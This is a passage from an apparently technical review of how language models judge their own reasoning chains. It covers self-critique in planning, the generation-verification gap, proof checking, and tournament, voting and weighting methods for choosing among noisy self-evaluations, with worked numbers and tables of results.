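In an earlier experiment by the same group, GPT-4's approval was unreliable in ordinary Blocksworld, where 38 of the 92 plans it approved were invalid. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) reported in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* that GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans, or 84%. That rate seems to show much worse judgment than in the later experiment, but they counted only the last plan from each run, and a run ended as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan. Most of the invalid plans were therefore counted because GPT-4 had accepted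 them.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, compared choosing with generating more directly. They sampled several answers to each question, had the same model pick the best, and compared the accuracy of its picks with that of answers drawn at random. The tasks covered grade-school mathematics, trivia, common misconceptions and instruction following. In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's picks were not significantly better than random ones. On GSM8K, picking lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat from 42.5% to 36.6% and raised that of GPT-4-turbo from 93.6% to 94.3%.

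The judgments may still have been useful despite the non-significant result. GPT-4-turbo's answers were nearly all correct, which left little room for improvement, and the strongest models improved slightly on almost every task. Models also chose better when Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers with ones that were easier to spot, such as numbers a hundred times too large or small. They could recognise these errors but had trouble with their own, more plausible mistakes.

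All these results are dated because they come from models released in 2024 or earlier, when models did not yet routinely reason at length before giving a verdict.

### Planning with the check spelled out

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (December 2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much better results from self-critique in planning. They used a similar loop but told the model how to check a plan. The prompt listed the rules of the task. For each action, the model had to look up its required conditions, check whether the current state met them, and write out the resulting state.

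The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Pro with up to ten rounds of critique. The last column is the gain from self-critique divided by the gain from a sound checker in the same loop. Logistics tasks involve delivering packages between cities, and Mini-Grid tasks involve moving a robot through locked rooms.

| Task | No critique | Self-critique | Sound checker | Share of the checker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
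| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

Taking the majority verdict of five critiques raised the first Blocksworld figure to 89.3%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained about 21 points on the same problems. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, improved modestly in Logistics and not at all in Blocksworld.

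Most of the gain from self-critique depended on the instructions for checking. On a separate set of Blocksworld problems, self-critique with the full prompt raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. Without the rules of the task, it reached 74.4%. When Bohnet and colleagues also removed the three-part procedure, it reached 64.0%, and when they asked only for a careful evaluation with step-by-step reasoning, it reached 57.5%. The model was allowed the same number of extra attempts in every case, so the gain must also have depended on how well it rejected wrong plans.

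These results again support the premise that a model can benefit from checking being easier than producing, at least in planning tasks with explicit rules. They also weaken the retrieval objection, because self-critique achieved most of the gain that the checker did even in Mystery Blocksworld, where familiar words could not help. The comparison with GPT-4 is imperfect because Bohnet and colleagues used newer models, put 16 worked plans in the prompt, and disguised the words differently. But their models date from October 2024, so the improvement did not depend on today's reasoning models. Most of the remaining errors were wrong plans that the model had accepted.

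### The argument from transformer architecture

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. A transformer can do many operations in parallel, but its fixed number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence in a single pass. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this limit in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* to argue that checking a chain is easier for a transformer than producing one.

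A deduction can be represented as a path through a network, where each point is a state of the reasoning and each link is a valid inference. To check a path, a transformer can look up all its links at once and confirm that they all exist. This puts checking in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate such circuits. Finding a path is harder because, depending on the type of network, it is at least as hard as every problem in NL or every problem in P, two classes that contain TC⁰. A transformer can't find paths in a single pass for networks of every size unless the relevant class equals TC⁰, which most complexity theorists think unlikely.

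This reply extends the first premise to transformers when each step of a deduction can be checked separately. It only partly supports the second premise, because it shows that some transformer could do the check, but not that training produces one. A model that writes a chain of thought also makes a new pass for every token, so it is not limited to the single pass that makes generation look so hard.

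The proof also assumes that the transformer has learned the right inferences. If a model has learned an invalid inference, it may use it when writing a chain and accept it when checking a chain. Even a perfectly executed check would then miss the error.

Feng and colleagues scored each chain by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, without checking any steps, so their experiments don't test the theorem. With this scoring, the best evaluator of a model's chains was usually another model.

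### The generation-verification gap

Even a model that checks well may learn nothing new from judging its own chains. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what the judgments add. Let G be the model that writes the answers, V the evaluator, and J(G) the average accuracy of G's answers. The evaluator gives answer y to problem x a score, and a function w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Reweighting changes the probability of each answer to

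G_w(y | x) ∝ G(y | x) × w(V's score for x, y),

and the generation-verification gap is the resulting change in accuracy:

gap(G, V) = J(G_w) − J(G).

In self-evaluation, G and V are the same model. If V simply accepts or rejects, the gap on one problem is the precision ceiling minus the model's solve rate. When the model solves the problem only some of the time, the gap is positive if V accepts correct chains at a higher rate than wrong ones. A positive gap shows that the judgments add information, but choosing well requires much more. With a solve rate of 30% and a ceiling of 66%, the gap is 36 points, but about a third of the chosen answers are still wrong.

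A model that is already accurate can have only a small gap, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room for improvement and then averages over problems. If accuracy on a problem rises from 40% to 55%, the gap is 15 points and the relative gap is 25%. If it rises from 90% to 94%, the gap is 4 points but the relative gap is 40%.

The study tested base models, which have had no training in following instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged each answer once. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models, including Llama-2 7B and two Qwen models with half a billion parameters, had a gap of zero or less with nearly every evaluation method, although they solved some of the problems. When models reasoned in writing before scoring each answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily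 with the computation used in pretraining, but the absolute gap did not.

The gap also depended on how the researchers asked the models for judgments. When they used the probability of the word "Correct" as the judgment, the gap was zero or negative for some medium-sized models, including Qwen-1.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Judgments with written reasoning gave a positive gap for every medium or large model. With a suitable threshold, though, the probability sometimes gave a larger gap than written reasoning did, as this comparison for Qwen-2 models shows.

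| Model size | Probability of "Correct" | Reasoning, then yes or no | Reasoning, then a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.4 points | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 1.5 billion | 5.3 points | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 4.7 points | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 72 billion | 2.4 points | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |

The smallest model's 3.4 points are an exception to the claim that such models can't improve themselves. Whether a model has a gap depends partly on the prompt and the threshold.

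Sudoku shows that a model may be unable to check an answer even when the check is easy. Large puzzles are hard to solve and easy to check, so the first premise clearly holds. Song and colleagues used small, four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them and gained 17 points by using its own judgments, far more than it gained on mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing. If all the puzzles had been equally hard for it, an evaluator five times as likely to accept a correct grid as a wrong one would have raised its accuracy to about 10%.

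Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data includes examples of checking mathematics but few of checking sudoku. That is close to what the retrieval objection would predict for smaller models. The success of the largest models suggests that enough general reasoning ability can make up for missing examples.

### Factual questions

Checking a fact takes no less computation than stating it, since both depend on whether the model has learned it. As Song and colleagues expected, self-evaluation added almost nothing on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and self-evaluation raised that by at most 0.3 percentage points.

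A model may recognise a fact that it can't recall, as people do. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. All the models learned to recognise correct answers before they could produce them. Further training on unrelated facts sharply reduced their ability to produce the answers, while recognition declined more slowly. When the researchers changed a fact in the training text, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one.

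The same pattern appeared in current models on real facts. GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time when asked about basketball games from around 2013. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. Models could both state and check facts that the training data covered well, such as recent stock-market prices, so the gap between stating and checking mostly closed. They could do neither for facts with very little coverage. More reasoning effort did not close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

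If GPT 5.4 judged its own basketball answers this accurately, 87% of the scores it accepted would be correct, compared with 50% of those it produced. But the researchers supplied the incorrect scores used in the test, and a model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject. Their test with weekly music charts also suggests this, because models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

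Davidson and colleagues therefore restore the premise that models check better than they solve, for facts that a model has partly learned, because the model can recognize these facts and not because checking takes less computation. This does not show that such judgments help a model choose among its own answers, and the near-zero result from Natural Questions is still evidence against that.

### Reasoning models

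The reasoning models that Lu and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from self-evaluation, even though the relative gap grows with pretraining, which suggests that the newest models should gain the most. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the models, because Song's group tested older ones, and older models also gained more in Lu's experiments.

If the reason is that these models already check their work as they write, they may still be better at checking than at solving. The second premise would then hold, but the third would fail. When models judged other models' solutions, Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics and logic.

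Self-evaluation helped a reasoning model in the search experiments by Buvanesh and colleagues, so the gain isn't always near zero. A model that overlooks a mistake in one chain may notice it when it compares several.

Written proofs are a harder test of checking, because a program can't just compare the final answer with a key. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had six models judge expert-graded proofs that language models had written for Olympiad problems. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored from 76.6% (Qwen3.5-35B) to 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

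The models sometimes accepted a flawed proof by repeating its faulty reasoning. In other cases they supplied a missing argument and then approved the proof as if it had included that argument. Being good at solving problems can therefore lead a model to approve proofs it should reject. Asking GPT-OSS-120B to repair each proof, and to reject any that needed a substantial repair, made this tendency to fill gaps useful for checking.

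Telling models to check every step helped in planning but not with proofs. A strict step-by-step prompt made them reject many correct proofs and reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27%. Naik and colleagues suggest that the prompt made models miss how a later part of a proof resolves an apparent problem in an earlier one. Whether a Blocksworld move is allowed depends only on the state before it, but a step in a written proof may depend on the whole argument, so it is less clear how to check it.

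Training a model to solve problems doesn't automatically teach it to check solutions well. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that models rewarded only for correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Papers such as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) train models directly to judge solutions.

### When the judgments are good enough

The planning results are the best evidence that self-evaluation can be enough to choose well. In Logistics, self-critique achieved 95% of the gain that a sound checker would have given. But this share was smaller on harder problems, even though the rules were explicit. It fell to 70% on the harder version of Logistics, and from 79% to 30% on the harder version of Mini-Grid.

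In mathematics, the gaps of two to five points in the Qwen-2 comparison show that the judgments contained some information, but not much. When Song and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often, which makes it hard to pick a single best chain.

The proof judgments are better, though still not good enough for hard problems. Suppose a judge accepts 87.7% of correct proofs and 12.3% of flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87.7%. If a model proves a theorem in 30% of its attempts, 75% of the accepted proofs will be correct, but that share falls to 27% if the model succeeds in only 5% of its attempts. A model may judge its own proofs less accurately than this, as self-preference and shared errors would suggest. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader built on OpenAI's o3 misgraded 28.9% of o3's proofs, a higher error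 rate than on the other models' proofs.

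## Ways to choose better with noisy self-evaluations

When correct chains are rare, even a fairly accurate evaluator accepts many wrong ones. If a better evaluator isn't available, the search can still have the same one compare chains, run it several times, use finer-grained scores from it, or give its scores less weight. These methods mainly reduce random error and some kinds of bias. They don't add knowledge the model lacks, so errors that the evaluator shares with the generator mostly remain.

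### Why a comparison can need less than a score

To choose a chain, a search only has to rank it above the others, which is easier than giving every chain an accurate score. In *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) appeal to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one shouldn't solve a harder problem as a step towards an easier one.

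Comparing two chains in one call also holds the evaluator's standard fixed. When a model scores them in separate calls, it may be stricter in one than in the other. Suppose a score is the chain's quality plus two random terms, one for the strictness of that call and one for everything else, each with a standard deviation of 1. If one chain is better by 1, it gets the higher score 69% of the time. If the model judges both chains in one call, the strictness term cancels out and this rises to 76%. Leniency that is the same in every call doesn't affect which chain best-of-N picks, so comparison helps only with the part that varies.

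Comparing chains can also separate those that would get the same score on their own. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding problem for which a small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs, four of them correct. When the model scored each program alone, it gave 12 of them 10 out of 10, and the search picked one that was too slow for large inputs. When the model saw the programs in pairs, the difference in speed became apparent and the search picked a correct one.

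Comparison has its own drawbacks. Scoring 16 chains takes 16 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 120. The order of the two chains can also affect the verdict, as it did for the judges in Żatuchin's data, which isn't a problem when chains are scored separately. And a comparison produces a winner even when both chains are wrong, so a search can't use it to decide when to give up.

Comparing states in pairs also doesn't remove errors that recur across comparisons. A model that wrongly calculates that 10, 13, 13 can make 24 may repeat the mistake whichever state appears beside those numbers. In one worked example from Zhang and colleagues' prompt, both states can reach 24 and the answer is to pick one at random. A model that made this mistake and followed the example would choose 10, 13, 13 over 6, 9, 13, which can make 24, about half the time.

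### A knockout tournament among unfinished chains

Zhang and colleagues use comparisons to guide a tree search. The model writes several possible first steps, and the search then repeats four operations:

1. Pair the unfinished chains at random.
2. Ask the model which chain in each pair is better, keep the winner and set the loser aside. Repeat with new pairs until only K chains remain.
3. Have the model write several continuations of each remaining chain.
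4. Enter the new chains in the next tournament, along with the ones set aside earlier.

In their illustration, the model writes three first steps and selects the first and third. It extends these two into five new chains. The second tournament includes these five chains and the rejected second step, which is among the winners this time.

The fourth operation gives wrongly rejected chains another chance. Earlier tree searches went back to a discarded chain only when the current ones scored below a preset threshold, and the random walk in VGB goes back with a probability that depends on the scores. With the fourth operation, an old chain returns whenever it wins its comparisons, so the model has to judge the old chains again in every round.

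In a knockout tournament, one wrong comparison can eliminate the best chain. If the best of 16 chains wins each comparison 80% of the time, it wins all four rounds only 41% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent comparisons for each pair raises this to 64%, but uses 45 model calls instead of 15.

Some pairs need more comparisons than others, so a second version of the algorithm, called dueling, repeats each comparison until the winner is clear. After r comparisons, of which one chain has won a share p̂, it calculates a margin of uncertainty

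ĉ = √(log(4r² / δ) / (2r))

and stops once |p̂ − ½| is greater than ĉ − ε. Here δ is the acceptable chance of error, and ε is the size of a preference too weak to matter. A one-sided pair therefore uses fewer calls than a close one.

The theory behind this comes from a 2017 result on ranking with noisy comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues restate as their Lemma 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tournament returns a chain that the best chain would beat no more than ½ + ε of the time. For M chains, the number of comparisons it needs is on the order of

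(γ² × M / ε²) × log(1 / δ),

where γ allows for preferences that are not perfectly consistent with one another. The cost grows in proportion to the number of chains, and halving ε quadruples it.

The lemma assumes that repeated comparisons are independent and that the chains can be ranked so that each one wins more than half of its comparisons with any lower-ranked chain. The "best" chain is therefore the one the model usually prefers. If a shared error leads the model to prefer a wrong chain to a correct one 70% of the time, the wrong chain ranks higher, and extra comparisons make the tournament more likely to return it.

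Zhang and colleagues also extend the lemma to a whole tree, but the printed formula can't be right. It gives the chance of missing a good step in layer τ as 1 − δ^τ, which approaches 1 as δ gets smaller. The guarantee for a single tournament doesn't depend on this extension.

The experiments allowed at most three comparisons per pair of chains, far fewer than the theory requires. If δ and ε are both 0.1, for example, one chain has to win 13 comparisons in a row before the stopping rule applies. Dueling was therefore probably close to a majority vote over three comparisons.

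### What the GPT-3.5 results show

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 2024 with GPT-3.5, which newer models have surpassed. The results are still useful because the researchers tested parts of the method separately. The table gives accuracy on AQuA's 254 algebra questions and on 100 Game of 24 puzzles, along with the average number of prompt tokens per problem.

| Tree search with | AQuA | Prompt tokens | Game of 24 | Prompt tokens |
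|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per chain | 57.1% | 5,415 | 34.3% | 12,205 |
| Several scores per chain | 57.6% | 13,459 | 40.0% | 40,825 |
| Comparisons | 59.0% | 6,299 | 36.3% | 11,963 |
| One score per chain, discarded chains kept | 58.0% | 8,135 | 39.0% | 23,178 |
| Comparisons, discarded chains kept | 61.4% | 14,627 | 40.0% | 21,003 |
| The same, with up to three comparisons per pair | 63.0% | 52,044 | 41.0% | 60,578 |

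Comparing chains instead of scoring them raised results by about two points on each test with almost no extra computation. But the standard deviation between runs of the same method was two to five points, so this gain could be due to chance. On the Game of 24, scoring each chain several times did better than comparing them but used more than three times as many tokens.

Keeping discarded chains helped more than comparison did on the puzzles. Combined with ordinary scoring, keeping them added 4.7 points on the Game of 24 and 12.2 points on a set of 30 small Sudoku grids. Comparison alone added 5.6 points on the Sudoku grids. Much of the improvement on puzzles therefore came from recovering chains the model had wrongly rejected, and less from better judgments.

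Programs also did some of the checking by removing grids with repeated digits and any finished calculation that didn't equal 24. The search stopped once it had a solution.

AQuA is a better test of self-evaluation because no program checked the answers. A majority vote over 15 ordinary chains reached 58.4% accuracy there, more than tree search with single scores. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 chains so that the vote would generate about as much text as their method. But the version of their method with up to three comparisons per pair used about 25 times as many prompt tokens as the vote, and each question cost about ten times as much. Going from three comparisons per pair to eight raised accuracy only from 63.0% to 64.7% and used two and a half times as many prompt tokens.

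Noisy scores appear to have lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Tree search with single scores solved 59.3% of the problems, compared with 68.8% for one ordinary chain. The full method with repeated comparisons solved 73.0%.

### Comparisons without elimination

V1-Infer, which Singh and colleagues published in March 2026, compares finished chains and doesn't eliminate any until it makes the final choice. The model sees two chains and rates each from 1 to 10. The higher-rated chain wins, and the win counts for more if the ratings are far apart:

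weight = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, τ).

The constant τ sets a small minimum weight, so that even a near-tie counts. A chain's overall score is the weight of the comparisons it won divided by the total weight of its comparisons, with half credit for a tie. Suppose a chain beats one rival by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7. The weights are 6/9 and 1/9, so its score is 6/7, or 0.86, although it won only one of its two comparisons. The weighting helps if wide margins are more reliable than narrow ones, but it does harm if the model gives a wide margin to a chain whose mistake it can't recognise.

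V1-Infer starts by pairing chains at random and adds comparisons until each chain has had a minimum number. It then ranks the chains by their current scores and pairs neighbours that have not yet been compared, as in a Swiss chess tournament. This uses the remaining calls on chains with similar scores, where a verdict is most likely to change the ranking. For 16 chains, Singh and colleagues allowed 16, 32 or 48 comparisons.

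The models judged their own chains, without the special training in comparison that another part of the study tested. With 16 chains per problem, GPT-OSS-20B scored 73.3% on CodeContests with V1-Infer and 66.1% with pointwise scoring, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 46.1% and 39.4%. On LiveCodeBench, V1-Infer's gain over pointwise scoring was 8.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 4.3 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On HMMT, the gains were 10.0 and 6.7 points, but HMMT has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain is three problems.

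A test on real software issues gave a similar result. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, then judged them using only the issue description and the code changes. Choosing by comparison resolved 33.3% of the issues, while choosing by pointwise scores resolved 28.3% and taking the first patch resolved 26.3%.

The pointwise method scored each chain once, while 48 comparisons among 16 chains evaluate each chain six times on average, so some of V1-Infer's advantage may come from the extra evaluations. Singh and colleagues partly addressed this by limiting both methods to 64 calls, including the calls that wrote the chains. Qwen3-4B-Instruct then averaged about 45% on the coding tests with comparisons and 33% with scores. But the extra calls in pointwise scoring went to writing and scoring more chains, which can lower accuracy if wrong chains get the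 top scores. Scoring the same 16 chains several times would have been a fairer test.

The choice of pairs also mattered. With 48 comparisons on a newer set of 131 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.3% with V1-Infer's pairing and 72.5% with random pairs. On the hard problems in that set, V1-Infer raised accuracy from 40.2% for an average chain to 63.9%. On the easy ones, chains were already right 99.3% of the time on average.

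A model can also use extra calls to merge several chains into a new one. Singh and colleagues found that doing this repeatedly lowered coverage, because merging lost correct answers that only a few chains had reached. V1-Infer avoids this loss because it chooses among the original chains. The researchers also combined the two methods on AIME. They compared the chains after every second round of merging and kept the best eight of 16. This reached 93.3% accuracy in less time than merging alone took to reach a similar level.

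### When repeated verdicts lower accuracy

A search can also ask for the same accept-or-reject verdict several times and follow the majority. Iyengar works out exactly when this lowers the precision ceiling. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-positive and false-positive rates with one call, and T_k and F_k the rates with a majority of k calls, where k is odd. For a problem with solve rate p, the ceiling with k calls is

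p × T_k / (p × T_k + (1 − p) × F_k).

The ceiling falls as F_k/T_k rises, so k calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁.

Repeated calls lower the ceiling if they raise the false-positive rate by a larger factor than the true-positive rate. A higher false-positive rate does not necessarily lower the ceiling, because the true-positive rate may rise by an even larger factor.

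A majority vote over three self-evaluations can accept more wrong chains than a single evaluation does. Suppose 40% of wrong chains contain a convincing mistake, and each call independently accepts these chains with probability 0.8 and other wrong chains with probability 0.05. One call then accepts 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 35%, of the wrong chains. If each call accepts a chain with probability q, a majority of three accepts it with probability 3q² − 2q³. That is about 0.9 for the convincing wrong chains and under 0.01 for the others, so the false-positive rate rises from 35% to 36.3%.

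If each call accepts a correct chain with probability 0.9, a majority of three accepts it with probability 0.972, an 8% increase, so three calls help. If each call accepts it with probability 0.98, a majority of three raises that by only 1.9%, so three calls hurt. The table shows the ceilings for p = 0.3.

| Calls per chain | Wrong chains accepted | Ceiling if one call accepts 90% of correct chains | Ceiling if one call accepts 98% |
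|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 52.4% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 53.5% | 54.1% |
| 9 | 39.2% | 52.2% | 52.2% |

Calling the evaluator nine times gives worse results than calling it once, even in cases where three calls help. With nine calls, the evaluator accepts nearly every correct chain, but it also almost always accepts convincing wrong chains, which are the only wrong chains that matter.

A majority vote discards useful information here, because the evaluator approves correct chains in a larger share of calls than convincing wrong ones. Accepting a chain only if all three calls approve it would raise the two ceilings to 60% and 66%, but the evaluator would then reject more correct chains (27% in the first case), so the search would have to sample more. Averaging numerical scores also preserves the difference between an approval rate of 80% and one of 90%. Neither method helps if the model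 approves a mistake as often as correct work, which a strong shared error can cause.

Extra verdicts also use calls that could have produced more chains. Suppose each chain and each verdict takes one call, and the search is limited to eight calls. It can judge four chains once each or two chains three times each. If a single verdict accepts 90% of correct chains, the first plan succeeds 49.5% of the time and the second 42.4%, even though the second has the higher ceiling.

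Iyengar compared a single call with a majority vote of nine calls spread over eight judges, and the results differed by benchmark. On MATH-500, the majority accepted 5.2% more wrong answers and 2.6% more correct ones. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, although the average stayed at about 72%. On GPQA, the majority accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions, and the average rose from 56.9% to 63.8%. Asking one model nine times would probably help less than asking this mix of judges.

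Developers can use labelled problems to work out how many calls are worth making. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, estimates the error rates from 32 chains per problem, then divides a fixed budget between chains and verdicts. On new problems, its best versions came within 0.1 points of the best division in hindsight. Always using nine calls lost 1.7 points on MATH-500, compared with 0.1 for always using one. On GPQA, the losses were 3.8 and 2.6 points.

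### Finer scores and separate criteria

A single call contains more information than the score the model writes. Suppose a model scores one chain from 1 to 5 and gives "5" a probability of 0.9 and "4" a probability of 0.1. For another chain, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The most likely score is 5 for both, so they tie. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, published in July, use the expected score instead:

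expected score = Σ (probability of score v) × v.

This gives 4.9 for the first chain and 4.6 for the second. Kwok and colleagues use a 20-level scale, show the model two attempts at once, and average the expected scores over repeated calls and separate criteria.

They tested these changes on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged pairs of attempts by other models, with one success and one failure in each pair. The table shows how often the successful attempt got the higher score.

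| Change | Before | After | Error it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one score level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% | Rounding and ties |
| From one evaluation to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% | Random error |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% | Bias towards one aspect of the attempt |

The three criteria were whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the right form and whether the logs showed errors. A model prompted to judge only whether an attempt is correct may base its judgment on whichever aspect stands out most. Using three criteria also requires more evaluations, so part of the gain may come from averaging.

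Finer scores produce fewer ties, but they can turn some ties into mistakes. Kwok and colleagues had the model compare two attempts at speeding up a database query, and repeated the comparison 100 times. With written scores from 1 to 5, the model preferred the correct attempt 12 times, tied 88 times and never preferred the wrong one. With expected scores on the same scale, it preferred the correct attempt 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. With expected scores on a 20-level scale, the figures were 77 and 23. Breaking the original ties by tossing a coin would have favoured the correct attempt about 56 times, so the finer scores added real information.

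To reduce the effect of presentation order, Kwok and colleagues first arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each attempt is shown first in one comparison and second in another. They then compare the leaders from this round with all the other attempts. With 20 attempts and three leaders, this takes at most 74 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

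On Terminal-Bench, with 20 attempts per task, an average attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. This method chose a successful attempt for 66.2% of tasks using 4,723 comparisons in total, V1-Infer for 65.6% using 4,200, and comparing every pair for 67.4% using 13,111. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first few comparisons per attempt, and the two tournaments performed about equally well.

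In the main test, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task, and selecting among them raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%. Coverage was 92.1%, so the method closed a little over a third of the gap. This took a lot of computation, because the method evaluated each pair 24 times, eight times for each criterion.

The method also needs token probabilities, which the developers of some leading models don't provide. To work around this, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and supply the scores. With one evaluation per pair, this ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% when GPT-5.5 wrote the scores itself. Because the workaround uses a second model, it is no longer pure self-evaluation. The judge in the main tests was also a different model from the one that made the attempts, so the results don't show how well finer scores work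 when the two share errors.

### Limiting trust in the evaluator

If an evaluator sometimes gives its highest scores to wrong chains, the search can rely on it less. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, published in November, combine an evaluator's score with how often the model writes a chain:

weight of a chain ∝ P(chain) × V(chain)^α.

P is the probability that the model writes the chain, V is the evaluator's score, and α sets how far to trust that score. When α is zero, the scores have no effect and a vote over the chains is an ordinary majority vote. As α grows, the highest-scoring chains dominate, as in best-of-N. When α is 1 and V is a calibrated probability of correctness, the weights give the same distribution as sampling chains from the model and keeping only the correct ones.

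An intermediate α can select the correct answer when both majority voting and best-of-N fail. In an earlier example, 30% of chains were correct and scored 8, 65% had an obvious mistake and scored 3, and 5% had a convincing mistake and scored 9. Best-of-N was right only 4% of the time with 64 chains. If the chains within each group all give the same answer, a majority vote fails too, because the obvious mistake is the most common answer. With α = 1, the weights are 2.4 for the correct answer, 1.95 for the obvious mistake and 0.45 for the convincing one. Given enough chains, the correct answer wins for any α between about 0.8 and 15.

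For finished chains, this amounts to a weighted vote like the one Taubenfeld and colleagues tested with self-evaluation. Fadeeva and colleagues apply the weights while the model is still writing. The model proposes a next step, and the search accepts it with probability (V × Q)^α, where V is the estimated probability that the step is correct and Q is the estimated probability that the chain will reach the right answer. If V is 0.9 and Q is 0.8, the search accepts the step 72% of the time when α is 1 and 19% of the time when α is 5.

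After five rejections, the search picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. It generates five chains independently this way, so an overrated step affects only one of them, and then takes a majority vote over their answers.

In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chains, and two verifiers based on a 7-billion-parameter model supplied V and Q. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. Compute is in trillions of operations per problem.

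| Method | Accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 47.9% | 2 |
| Majority vote, 25 chains | 56.2% | 45 |
| Weighted vote, 25 chains | 59.4% | 253 |
| Beam search using V | 46.0% | 339 |
| Beam search using Q, then majority vote | 60.7% | 217 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 1 | 59.5% | 195 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 63.1% | 290 |

Beam search using V did worse than a single chain, despite using more than 150 times as much compute. The new method with α = 10 was the most accurate, but it used over six times as much compute as the ordinary majority vote. With that much compute, the majority vote could have included many more chains. On MATH, which resembled the verifiers' training data, the new method scored 81.1%, hardly more than the weighted vote's 80.5%. Its advantage was larger on the other tests, where the verifiers were probably less reliable.

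Fadeeva and colleagues also added random noise to the verifiers' scores on 100 problems from each of three tests. Their method lost less accuracy than beam search, most clearly on science questions. This is good evidence that the method resists random errors, but not that it resists shared errors. All these experiments used trained verifiers, so someone using self-evaluation would have to choose α again on labelled problems.

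Weighting by frequency protects against overrated chains only if they are rare, but the model may make the same unrecognised mistake in many chains. If the convincing mistake in the example appeared in 40% of chains, it would be both more common and higher-scoring than the correct answer, and no value of α would cause the correct answer to be chosen.

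## Whether and why self-evaluation has been studied less than training

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues called noisy self-evaluation a "widespread yet understudied" problem. That description was fair at the time but is less accurate now, because research on imperfect evaluators grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. It is harder to establish whether training has received more attention. Surveys count papers on reasoning, but none of the available counts compares self-evaluation with training, so the claim that self-evaluation has been studied less is based on the impressions of people in the field.

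### Where the claim comes from

Zhang and colleagues observed that tree searches relied on the model's scores for its own reasoning, that these scores could change with the wording of a prompt, and that only a few "preliminary" methods dealt with this, such as measuring uncertainty or combining several chains. They mentioned training only as another way to get good chains, and didn't compare how much research had been done on self-evaluation and on training.

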